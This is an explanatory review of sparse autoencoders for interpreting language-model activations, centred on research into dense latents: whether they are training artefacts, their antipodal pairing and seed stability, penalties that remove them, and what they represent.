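# Sparse and dense features in autoencoders for interpreting neural network activations

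## What does a sparse autoencoder assume about a network's features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. For each piece of text the larger network reads, the SAE rebuilds the network's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions of them. It is called "sparse" because most of the dictionary is unused at any one moment. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

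Some of the information in a network may not suit a sparse dictionary. For example, a language model has to track how far it is into a sentence to predict a full stop, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that such positional information is relevant to every prediction. Information present on a large share of the text is called dense. Whether a sparse dictionary can represent it well depends on what the method assumes.

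### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, and this vector is the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers read from and add to one running vector per token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

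h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attn is the attention module, which moves information between tokens. MLP is a block that transforms each token's vector separately, and h′ is the stream after attention has added its output. The stream at any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything earlier components have added.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction. For example, the network marks a text as French by adding a multiple of one fixed vector, and the size of the multiple gives the feature's strength. The individual coordinates of the residual stream don't help find these directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that if one multiplies the residual stream vector by an invertible matrix and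 builds the inverse into the weights that read it, the model behaves identically but its coordinates are completely different.

A network may also store far more features than it has dimensions, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. This would be possible because, although an n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps it.

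Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

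A smaller case, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out in full, shows why sparsity matters so much. Take two independent features, each on with probability p and otherwise off, and store both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If only the first is on, h is 1. If only the second is on, h is −1. A decoder that assigns positive values to the first feature and negative values to the second makes no mistake in these cases, or when both are off. It fails only when both are on, because h is then 0 and looks like the empty case. The share of each feature's variance that the decoder recovers is

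R² = 1 − p / (1 − p)

This is about 0.99 for features that are on 1% of the time. It falls to 0.89 at 10%, 0.57 at 30%, and zero at 50%, where the decoder does no better than guessing the average. Superposition therefore works much better for rare features than for common ones. A trained network may therefore keep its dense features in dimensions of their own, as the toy networks did, though Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

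### The autoencoder

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, give the standard form in two equations:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The input x is an activation with n numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. The result f has M entries, with M much larger than n. Lieberum and colleagues call these learned units latents, to keep them apart from the features that the network is supposed to have. The decoder then adds up the columns of W_dec, one direction dᵢ per latent, each scaled by that latent's value:

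x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂, the reconstruction loss, in most designs together with a penalty on codes that are not sparse:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The coefficient λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The designs in common use differ mainly in how they bring about sparsity.

- L1 penalty: S(f) is the sum of the latents' values, and σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The penalty gives training a usable gradient, but it also pushes down the values of latents that should be active, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, note.
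- TopK: the encoder keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted this rule because it fixes the number of active latents directly and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK: the encoder keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so the budget holds only on average. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an SAE trained this way used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, one fixed threshold takes the place of the batch.
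- JumpReLU: each latent has its own learned threshold, below which its value becomes zero and above which it passes unchanged. The penalty counts the active latents, whatever their size.

### The assumption and the reasons for it

All these designs assume that an activation is the sum of a constant, a few dictionary directions and a small error. The constant is the bias b_dec, which can absorb any property present at the same strength on every token. Features that are usually present but vary in strength from token to token are a problem for this assumption.

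*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) separates the claim that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line from the claim that the network's state is a sparse sum of such representations. Researchers had often treated the two claims as one. The paper disputes the first. Dense features are a problem for the second, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats them as a case study in what SAEs do with data that break the sparsity assumption.

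Few researchers hold the assumption in its strongest form. Lieberum and colleagues write only that a significant fraction of activations seem to be sparse sums of meaningful directions. Barez and colleagues regard the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The loss function nevertheless trains the SAE to produce a sparse reconstruction of the whole activation.

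Researchers assume sparsity mainly because the problem has no single answer without it. An activation gives only n equations for M unknown coefficients, and because M is larger than n, it has infinitely many exact decompositions. Results from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering signals from few measurements, show that one can often recover a long vector from a short one if the long vector is mostly zeros. Shi and colleagues estimate that the short vector's length must be roughly the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. The assumption also had a precedent in neuroscience. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1990s decomposed natural images into sparse sums and found that the components resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex.

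In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. Many latents responded to recognisable things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or discussions of neuroscience.

This success is consistent with the assumption that the network is organised sparsely, but it doesn't establish it. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they may have missed a good deal of structure. Gao and colleagues add that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct any activation perfectly with one active latent per token, by having a direction for every possible input, but we would learn nothing about the network from it. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs whose directions barely move from their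 random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### L0 and density

Two numbers describe how sparse an SAE is. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. A latent's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. The densities of all the latents add up to L0, so the mean density is L0 divided by the number of latents.

An SAE with 16,384 latents, the smallest standard size in Gemma Scope, and an L0 of 80 has a mean density of 80 / 16,384, or about 0.5%. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens is about 60 times denser than average, but it contributes only 0.3 to the L0 of 80. A hundred such latents would contribute 30, more than a third of the total, while making up 0.6% of the dictionary.

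Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if its density exceeds 0.1, and most later work can be interpreted using that threshold. The threshold is a convention, about 20 times the mean density in the example but more than 1,000 times the mean in an SAE with a million latents and the same L0.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Density is a property of a trained autoencoder's latents, so it can differ between autoencoders trained on the same network. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs tend to have more latents above 10% density than Gated SAEs, an earlier design in which a separate gate determines which latents are active.

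A dense feature, by contrast, is part of the network whether or not anyone trains an autoencoder. Dense latents might not match dense features. A latent might fire often because of an accident of training and correspond to nothing the network represents, or a dense feature might be spread over many latents, none of which fires often.

A dense subspace is the space that several dense features span. For example, three dense features with independent directions span a three-dimensional subspace, but so do any other three independent directions inside it. A method can therefore find the correct subspace and still get every individual direction wrong. When sparsity no longer singles out particular directions, rotated ones may fit the data just as well.

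Finally, a feature can need several dimensions and still be rare. The best-known example is the days of the week. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE dictionary directions by similarity and found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two openly available language models, the activations for the seven days lay in order around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so this feature violates the claim about one-dimensional representations, but it is still sparse because most tokens have nothing to do with weekdays. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) has since challenged the circular interpretation, using sets of texts that are identical except for the weekday at the end. If the challenge is right, the days may be closer to several ordinary sparse features than to one two-dimensional feature. Weekdays are rare in either case. The same study collected 49,678 distinct excerpts ending in a weekday from 574,217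 documents, about one for every twelve documents.

### The tools that supply the evidence

Most evidence about dense features comes from a few measurements and interventions. The most common measure of an SAE's quality is how much the model's next-token cross-entropy loss rises when researchers replace x with x̂ while the model runs. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that, for JumpReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the loss rises by 0.450 at an L0 of 19 but by only 0.008 at an L0 of roughly 640.

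The same result can look excellent or poor depending on the baseline. Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4. On a scale where setting the activations to zero counts as 0%, the model kept 98.2% of its performance. But its loss was about what would be expected from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

Variance explained measures how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. It is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The first direction captures as much variance as any single direction can, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variance as possible.

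*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a few extremely large values in the middle layers of the models studied caused the first principal component to hold between 70% and 99.9% of all variance. An SAE that reconstructs this one direction well gets a high score almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

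A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a known property, such as the language of a text, from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Gao and colleagues used probes on single latents to check whether an SAE had found the properties in 61 labelled datasets. If a probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. A probe can also fail when the information is present. In the example with two features in one number, no linear readout recovers more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

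Testing whether the network uses a direction requires intervening on its activations. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to an activation x, and the researcher observes how the model's output changes. Templeton and colleagues used steering to check that latents influenced the output in ways that fitted the text on which they fired. Ablation removes the part of x that lies along a direction or within a subspace. For a direction d of length one, the ablated activation is x − (d·x)d. For a subspace, it is x − UUᵀx, where the columns of U form an orthonormal basis of the subspace. Some experiments replace the removed part with a constant, since the network may never produce a value of zero there.

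If ablating a subspace makes the model's predictions worse, that is evidence that the network uses something in the subspace, but not evidence about which directions inside it are the network's features. This limitation matters for dense features. It arises because the matrix UUᵀ stays the same when one rotates the axes within the subspace, so the ablation has the same outcome whichever axes one chose.

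## Are latents that fire often a product of training?

SAEs trained on language models usually have a small group of latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. For some time, researchers tended to dismiss these latents. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal research notes, Brian Chen and Josh Batson write that their team often assumed this activity was uninterpretable noise.

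The assumption was reasonable because frequent latents are hard to describe. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used a language model to write explanations for more than 7,000 latents and scored how well each explanation predicted where its latent fires. Latents with low scores fired more often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had seen the same tendency in 2024 in their JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, although the frequent latents became easier to interpret as the SAEs became sparser.

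Few latents fire often. In the 2024 SAEs, which had about 131,000 latents each, fewer than 0.06% fired on more than 10% of tokens. That is at most about 79 latents per SAE, though even that many can account for a noticeable share of the L0.

Dense latents remain even in a much larger dictionary. Chen and Batson examined the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. This kind of model predicts the outputs of a network's MLP blocks instead of reconstructing an activation. They had expected feature splitting, in which a general latent is replaced by several narrower ones as the dictionary grows, to break up any dense latents. They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten that remained.

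In a 2025 workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, Stolfo and colleagues still considered it an open question whether latents that fire often come from the training procedure or from the activations.

### Removing the subspace and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested the question in June 2025 by deleting the part of the activations that the dense latents reconstruct and checking whether new dense latents appeared. They worked on the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, in four steps:

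1. Train a TopK SAE on the activations from one billion tokens of web text, then measure each latent's density on 100 million tokens from another collection of text.
2. Take the dense latents and find the subspace they span.
3. Remove this subspace from every activation and train a new SAE from scratch on what remains.
4. As a control, remove the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents instead, and train a third SAE.

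Sun and colleagues did this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned far fewer dense latents than the original SAE or the control. They describe the number as virtually none.

The dense latents must depend on something in the subspace that the researchers removed, because the new SAE didn't form a fresh set of them from the remaining activations. It would have done so if SAE training turned any set of activations into a few frequent latents and many rare ones. The control shows that removing just any set of directions doesn't have this effect.

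The use of TopK makes the result more convincing. A TopK SAE uses k latents on each token, so the densities always add up to k and the removal couldn't reduce total activity. After the removal, the SAE spread that activity over latents that were each fairly rare.

The control matches the number of latents removed but not the amount of variance removed. Dense latents probably carry more variance than others, since they are active more often and Sun and colleagues found that one pair of them typically lies close to the first principal component. A control that removed an equal share of the variance would be stronger.

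Dense latents become more common in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B, where they span a quite different subspace than in the middle layers. This makes the layer used in the published comparison, which covers one model, somewhat unusual.

Dense latents could also be left over from incomplete training, in which case they should disappear as training goes on. Sun and colleagues counted the dense latents throughout training for each SAE in the experiment, and the counts levelled off within roughly the first 100,000 steps. Incomplete training is therefore an unlikely cause. The loss function could still be one, because it stays the same throughout training, so any kind of latent it favours would persist too.

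The retraining test shows that something in the activations causes dense latents. It doesn't show that each dense latent is a feature of the network, because removing a subspace gives the same result whichever directions inside it are the features. It also doesn't test whether the network uses the subspace, since the researchers trained new SAEs on the altered activations but didn't measure how the language model behaved without the subspace.

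### Pairs of opposite latents

The dense latents also have an unusual geometry. Many of them come in antipodal pairs, which are two latents that point in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of [ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) ]

eᵢ is the encoder direction of latent i, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions. For each latent, one computes this product of cosines with every other latent and keeps the largest value. If two latents are exact opposites, both cosines are −1 and the product is 1. If they are perpendicular, the product is 0.

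Two identical latents would also score 1, so Sun and colleagues checked the cosines separately. They found that scores were close to 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

The score rises strongly with density. Most dense latents, particularly those that fire on more than 30% of tokens, score above 0.9. Since neither cosine can exceed 1 in size, such a score means that the two encoder directions are within about 26 degrees of exactly opposite, and so are the two decoder directions. The same trend appeared in a TopK SAE for GPT-2, a TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and JumpReLU SAEs at two layers of Gemma 2 2B.

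An earlier workshop paper by Sun and colleagues, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), adds that the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token. A latent's value can't go below zero, so the SAE needs two latents to cover one line, one for each direction. The split into two latents therefore comes from the SAE's design, although the line itself is a property of the activations.

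Paired latents share a line, so a hundred dense latents in perfect pairs would cover only 50 lines. The densities within a pair also add up. If one latent fires on 35% of tokens and its partner on 45%, the SAE uses that line on 80% of tokens. A property can therefore be present in most of the text even if no single latent fires on more than half of the tokens.

The workshop paper also found that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector. One possible explanation is that both represent a quantity that is nearly always present. The bias would then supply its average level, and the latents would supply the variation around it.

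Not all dense latents come in antipodal pairs, however. Anthropic looked for such pairs among the ten densest latents of its cross-layer transcoder and found none. The two that seemed most opposite in meaning, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson see no reason to expect SAE and transcoder latents to match, since an SAE latent represents part of an activation and a transcoder latent represents part of a computation. Dense latents appear under both training objectives, but whether they form pairs seems to depend on the objective.

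### Stability across random seeds

Researchers can also separate the effects of the data from those of training by training several SAEs on the same activations and changing only the random seed that sets their initial weights. Any differences between the SAEs then come from the training run. In a workshop paper, Sun and colleagues report that the subspace spanned by the dense latents was robust to the seed, although the individual latents were not.

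This is good evidence that the activations determine the subspace. It is also evidence against treating any one dense latent as a feature, because another run would have produced different directions in the same space. In their later paper, Sun and colleagues explain that this might happen because dense latents are active together very often, so a rotated set of directions reconstructs the activations about as well as the network's own directions. Chen and Batson suggest that some of the dense latents they couldn't interpret might be parts of a subspace that is easier to interpret as a whole.

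Latents that are not dense also often fail to recur across training runs with different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward (MLP) layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. A dense latent's failure to recur is therefore not a sign that it is noise.

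In the largest study of this kind, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10%, which the researchers called unstable, recurred in 5% or fewer.

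The unstable latents were mostly rare. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable latents, so the study isn't directly about dense latents. But it found a similar pattern: the unstable latents of one SAE lay in much the same subspace as those of another. The subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation space, and any two subspaces that large must overlap to some extent, so its recurrence is less informative than that of a small subspace.

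Gerasimov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, of which 80 had their own directions and the other 20 all lay in one plane. They made each activation by adding up eight features, then trained SAEs with several random seeds. The SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly every time. The latents for the 20 features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, and they matched the true features poorly.

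These artificial features were all fairly common, but none was dense by the usual standard. Eight of the 100 were active at a time, so each was present in about 8% of the examples. The 20 were unstable because they shared too few dimensions. A stable subspace with unstable latents can therefore arise from crowding as well as from density, and finding this pattern in a real network doesn't show which is responsible.

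The training method also affects how much the latents vary between seeds. In the GPT-2 experiments, almost no latents were unstable in SAEs with an L1 penalty, although these SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents in TopK SAEs only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

### A penalty on frequent latents

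While some researchers were arguing that dense latents reflect the network, others were removing them. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a 2025 Google DeepMind post, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith point out that the usual sparsity penalty constrains only the total of the latents' densities, because L0 is their sum. One latent that fires on 30% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as 60 latents that each fire on 0.5%. The penalty therefore does not specifically discourage a frequent latent that helps with reconstruction. The same is true of TopK, which fixes the sum through k.

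The DeepMind researchers added a term that grows with the square of the density. If pᵢ is the density of latent i, the new penalty has the form

λ × Σᵢ pᵢ (1 + pᵢ / p₀)

The constant p₀ is the density above which the extra term dominates. Far below p₀ the penalty is nearly the same as before, and far above it the penalty grows with the square of the density. With p₀ = 0.1 and the factor λ left out, the total penalty for the 60 rare latents is now 0.315, slightly more than the old 0.3. The penalty for the latent that fires on 30% of tokens is 1.2, four times as much as before.

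They also considered penalising only the squared densities. For a fixed average density, this amounts to minimising the variance of the densities, which pushes both very rare and very frequent latents towards the average. Keeping the ordinary L0 term leaves the lower part of the distribution roughly unchanged.

To test the penalty, they trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty largely eliminated the high-frequency latents and did not noticeably affect the rest of the distribution. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

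Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) had raised the possibility that Gated SAEs, which have fewer latents that fire very often, already reconstruct activations almost as well as is possible without such latents. The later finding that removing these latents makes reconstruction only slightly worse is evidence against that, at least for this layer and model.

The effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the scores. The researchers had a language model write an explanation of each latent from examples, then use that explanation to predict the latent's activity on other text. The latent's score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values. When all latents counted equally, the scores showed no clear pattern, and the JumpReLU variants did slightly worse than Gated and TopK SAEs.

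Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that averaging interpretability scores equally across latents is misleading because it hides latents that fire often and are uninterpretable. In their extreme example, most of an SAE's latents each detect one specific pair of adjacent tokens, while the few others reconstruct the whole activation without any sparsity. If 2,000 of 16,384 latents do the reconstruction and score 0, while the pair detectors score 1, the average is 0.88, even though the SAE has explained almost nothing about the activations.

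They recommend weighting each latent's score by its density. This gives the expected score of a latent picked at random from those active on the text, which is closer to what a researcher sees when inspecting a piece of text. If the pair detectors each fire on 0.01% of tokens and the other 2,000 latents each fire on half of all tokens, the weighted average in the example falls to about 0.001.

With this weighting, the new penalty tended to beat the standard one, although Gated SAEs scored best at low L0. Most SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose, but those trained with the new penalty became more interpretable again beyond a certain point. The researchers had no good explanation for this increase.

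DeepMind later used a version of the idea in a public release. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe training SAEs for the Gemma 3 models with one penalty for missing a target L0 and a second for high-frequency latents. They report that an aggressive version of the second penalty can eliminate every latent with a density above 10%. In the SAEs they scored, the more frequent latents that remained were still slightly less interpretable than the rare ones.

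The original Gemma Scope SAEs had no such penalty, so a low count of dense latents in the Gemma 3 SAEs doesn't mean that Gemma 3 has fewer dense features than Gemma 2.

### Does the penalty solve the problem or hide it?

Dense latents seem to need both a certain kind of subspace in the activations and a loss that allows a latent to fire often. In the retraining experiment, Sun and colleagues changed the activations but kept the training method the same, and the dense latents disappeared. DeepMind also removed them, by changing the loss on the same activations. This result is compatible with the retraining experiment and does not by itself show that dense latents are artefacts.

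A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that the frequent latents might be basis directions for dense subspaces, or for common features with several dimensions. Such latents would fire often and look uninterpretable at first glance. A penalty that split them into rarer latents could improve the SAE's interpretability scores while making it represent the network's features less accurately.

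An ordinary L0 penalty is the same for one latent that fires on 30% of tokens as for three that each fire on a different 10%. Under the new penalty, with p₀ = 0.1, replacing the one latent with the three lowers the penalty from 1.2 to 0.6. Replacing it with thirty latents at 1% each would lower it to 0.33. The new penalty therefore pushes training to divide a frequent latent into rarer ones, whether or not the division corresponds to anything in the network.

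Rajamanoharan and colleagues listed this risk in the post itself and added that Gated SAEs may do the same thing. In the 2024 counts, Gated SAEs had fewer latents above 10% density than JumpReLU SAEs, but about as many above 1%, or considerably more when the SAEs were less sparse. This is roughly what we would expect if Gated SAEs had split the most frequent latents into moderately frequent ones, although other explanations are possible.

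In one reply, someone from the DeepMind side agreed with the commenter that something pathological of this kind was quite plausible. They called the penalty an idea that others might find useful, and said the team would have checked it further if it were continuing its work on SAEs.

The commenter also called the penalty ad hoc. The standard sparsity loss relates to minimising the description length of the activations, but the commenter asked why the spread of the densities should matter as well as their mean. Another reply argued that ad hoc training methods are acceptable if the evaluation measures what one cares about, because such methods have often worked well in machine learning. The commenter agreed in principle but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure this.

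Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the latents could still get high scores. Comparing seeds showed that almost none of these latents were stable, a problem the scores had not revealed. The DeepMind researchers had not evaluated their SAEs extensively on other tasks, such as steering or probing.

Sun and colleagues generally agree with the commenter, and say that their results challenge efforts to eliminate dense latents with penalties. But they suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features and don't correspond to any dense feature.

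A latent that mixes several features can be dense even if each feature is rare. For example, if 20 independent features each appear on 2% of tokens and their directions lie close together, a latent that responds to any of them would fire on 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of tokens. That latent would count as very dense. It could also pass the retraining test, because removing the subspace that the features share would remove what the latent responds to.

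DeepMind's penalty could help with a latent like this, since dividing the latent might bring back the separate sparse features. But the same penalty would break up a feature that really is present in a third of the text. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that a better loss may have to target latents that combine sparse features without affecting those that represent a truly frequent one. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell the two kinds apart, and Sun and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

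## What do the dense latents represent?

One way to judge whether a dense latent matches a feature of the network is to find out what it responds to and how it affects the output. Sun and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B, using a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents for the residual stream at each of the model's 26 layers. They sorted dense latents into six classes, each with its own automated test, and chose cutoffs they considered reasonable. When a latent passed more than one test, as a few did, they assigned it to the class whose test they trusted more.

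### Position

Position latents depend on how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole input. To find them, Sun and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens and projected the activations onto each dense latent's decoder direction. They calculated the rank correlation between this projection and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the beginning of the input. A rank correlation of 1 or −1 means that one quantity always rises or always falls as the other rises, and 0 means no such trend. They counted a latent as a position latent if the absolute value of any of its correlations exceeded 0.4.

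They used the projection instead of the latent's value because the direction might encode position even on tokens where the value falls below the JumpReLU threshold and becomes zero.

Sentence and paragraph latents are prominent before layer 10, while latents that track position in the whole input occur throughout the model. These signals are useful on every token, as in the earlier example of predicting a full stop.

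A correlation of 0.4 means that distance accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the projection's ranks (0.4² = 0.16). Other things also change over the course of a sentence. For example, many sentences begin with an article or a pronoun, so a latent that fires on those words would correlate somewhat with position.

Individual examples are more convincing. One latent at layer 5 fires at the beginnings of paragraphs. It kept doing so when the researchers added extra line breaks as formatting, so it seems to respond to real paragraphs and not to the line-break character. Another fires at the beginnings of sentences but also strongly on topic sentences, so position may be only part of what it represents. Sentence and paragraph latents are hard to tell apart because full stops and line breaks tend to occur together. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of these latents may mix two related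 features.

Removing the latents would be a stronger test. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports such an experiment on image models, which divide pictures into patches as language models divide text into tokens. In one model, a probe identified a patch's exact position 99.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 22.9% when the researchers zeroed the SAE latents that were selective for position, but only to 99.1% when they zeroed a random set. Adding back the SAE's reconstruction error raised accuracy to between 57% and 93%, so a good deal of information about position lay outside the latents. The experiment wasn't specifically about dense latents, and a probe measures whether information is present, not whether the network uses it.

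Models also differ in how they receive information about position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) identified five attention heads in GPT-2's early layers that pass this information on. Across different occurrences of the same token, 61% to 67% of the variance in what these heads wrote was a linear function of the position vector. Gemma 2 has no such vector and instead uses rotary position encoding, which affects where a head attends but doesn't add absolute position to the values the head passes on. Gemma 2's position latents therefore can't simply be copies of a position vector, and the GPT-2 result doesn't replicate the finding of those latents.

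### Content words

In the early layers, many dense latents separate words that carry meaning from words that mainly serve grammar. Sun and colleagues recorded when each dense latent fired on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts with a part-of-speech tag for every word. Most single parts of speech, such as verbs, were poor predictors of when the latents fired, but a combined category of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) was a better one.

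They measured the fit by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Because the tag and the latent's activity are both binary here, the AUC is the average of the share of the latent's active tokens that are meaningful words and the share of its inactive tokens that are not. The cutoff for the class is 0.75, and many early dense latents reach about 0.8. A latent would score 0.8, for example, if meaningful words made up 80% of the tokens on which it fires and 20% of the tokens on which it doesn't.

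That leaves many exceptions, some of them systematic. In one pair at layer 2, the first latent fires on meaning-heavy words, and the second fires on function words such as "the" and "in" but also on proper nouns, which the grammatical grouping puts with the meaning-heavy words.

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports that latents selected for a part of speech also respond to spelling and to base forms that words share, so a latent that predicts a grammatical category may partly reflect how the words are written.

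It makes sense that such a signal is active on most tokens, since every word either belongs to the group or doesn't, and membership affects which words can come next.

### The topic of the passage

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text. Each fires on a specific topic within one passage, but the topic changes between passages. In one text, a latent at layer 12 fires on facts about a casino, and its antipodal partner fires on the search for a buyer. In another text, the first latent fires on healthcare and the second on a press conference. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents. They suggest that the line the two latents share acts as a register that holds the currently active topic.

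To test this, they gave Gemma 2 2B a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair had fired. They let the model continue the passage without steering, then generated two more continuations, steering towards a different latent in each. To steer, they removed the pair's subspace from the activation and added the chosen latent's direction at twice the strength it had earlier in the passage. A second language model labelled each continuation as more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.

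They then counted how many of the verdicts that steering flipped from one latent to the other went the intended way. If steering only made the text more random, about half would. A pair counted as context-binding if more than 75% did, and one pair at layer 13 reached 81.5%.

The researchers also repeated the judging with example phrases taken from other passages. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, which lie between layers 12 and 17, the judge called 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the phrases came from the same passage and 53% to 80% when they came from other passages.

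The rise would be expected if a latent's meaning depends on the passage. But phrases from elsewhere would probably be harder to match for any latent, because a continuation resembles the passage it continues, and that would explain some of the rise. Running the same procedure on ordinary sparse latents would show how large this effect is. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the latents could represent a general property too abstract for the judge to recognise.

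The steering result is still stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the activation along this line changes what the model writes about. Text nearly always has a current topic, so a register would be in use on most tokens. It would also need far fewer directions than giving every possible topic its own. If the register interpretation is right, these latents conflict with both the sparsity assumption and researchers' usual expectation that a direction has the same meaning in every text.

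### The first letter of the next token

At layer 25, the last layer, some latents promote or suppress large groups of tokens that start with the same letter. Sun and colleagues found these alphabet latents from the weights alone. The model's unembedding matrix converts its final state into a score, or logit, for each token, so multiplying a latent's decoder direction by this matrix gives the latent's direct effect on every score. A latent counts as an alphabet latent if at least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes most, or of the 100 it suppresses most, start with the same character.

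The test picked out 114 latents at layer 25. Only 21 were dense, but they made up about 20% of the layer's dense latents. One dense latent fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its top 100 tokens start with R. Other latents are narrower and rarer, such as one that fires on tokens starting with "br" (0.6% of tokens). Sun and colleagues attribute the mixture of broad and narrow latents to feature splitting.

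Alphabet latents are dense only at the last layer, just before the model makes a prediction. The model predicts at every token, and a signal that raises or lowers the scores of a large group of tokens could be useful for many of those predictions.

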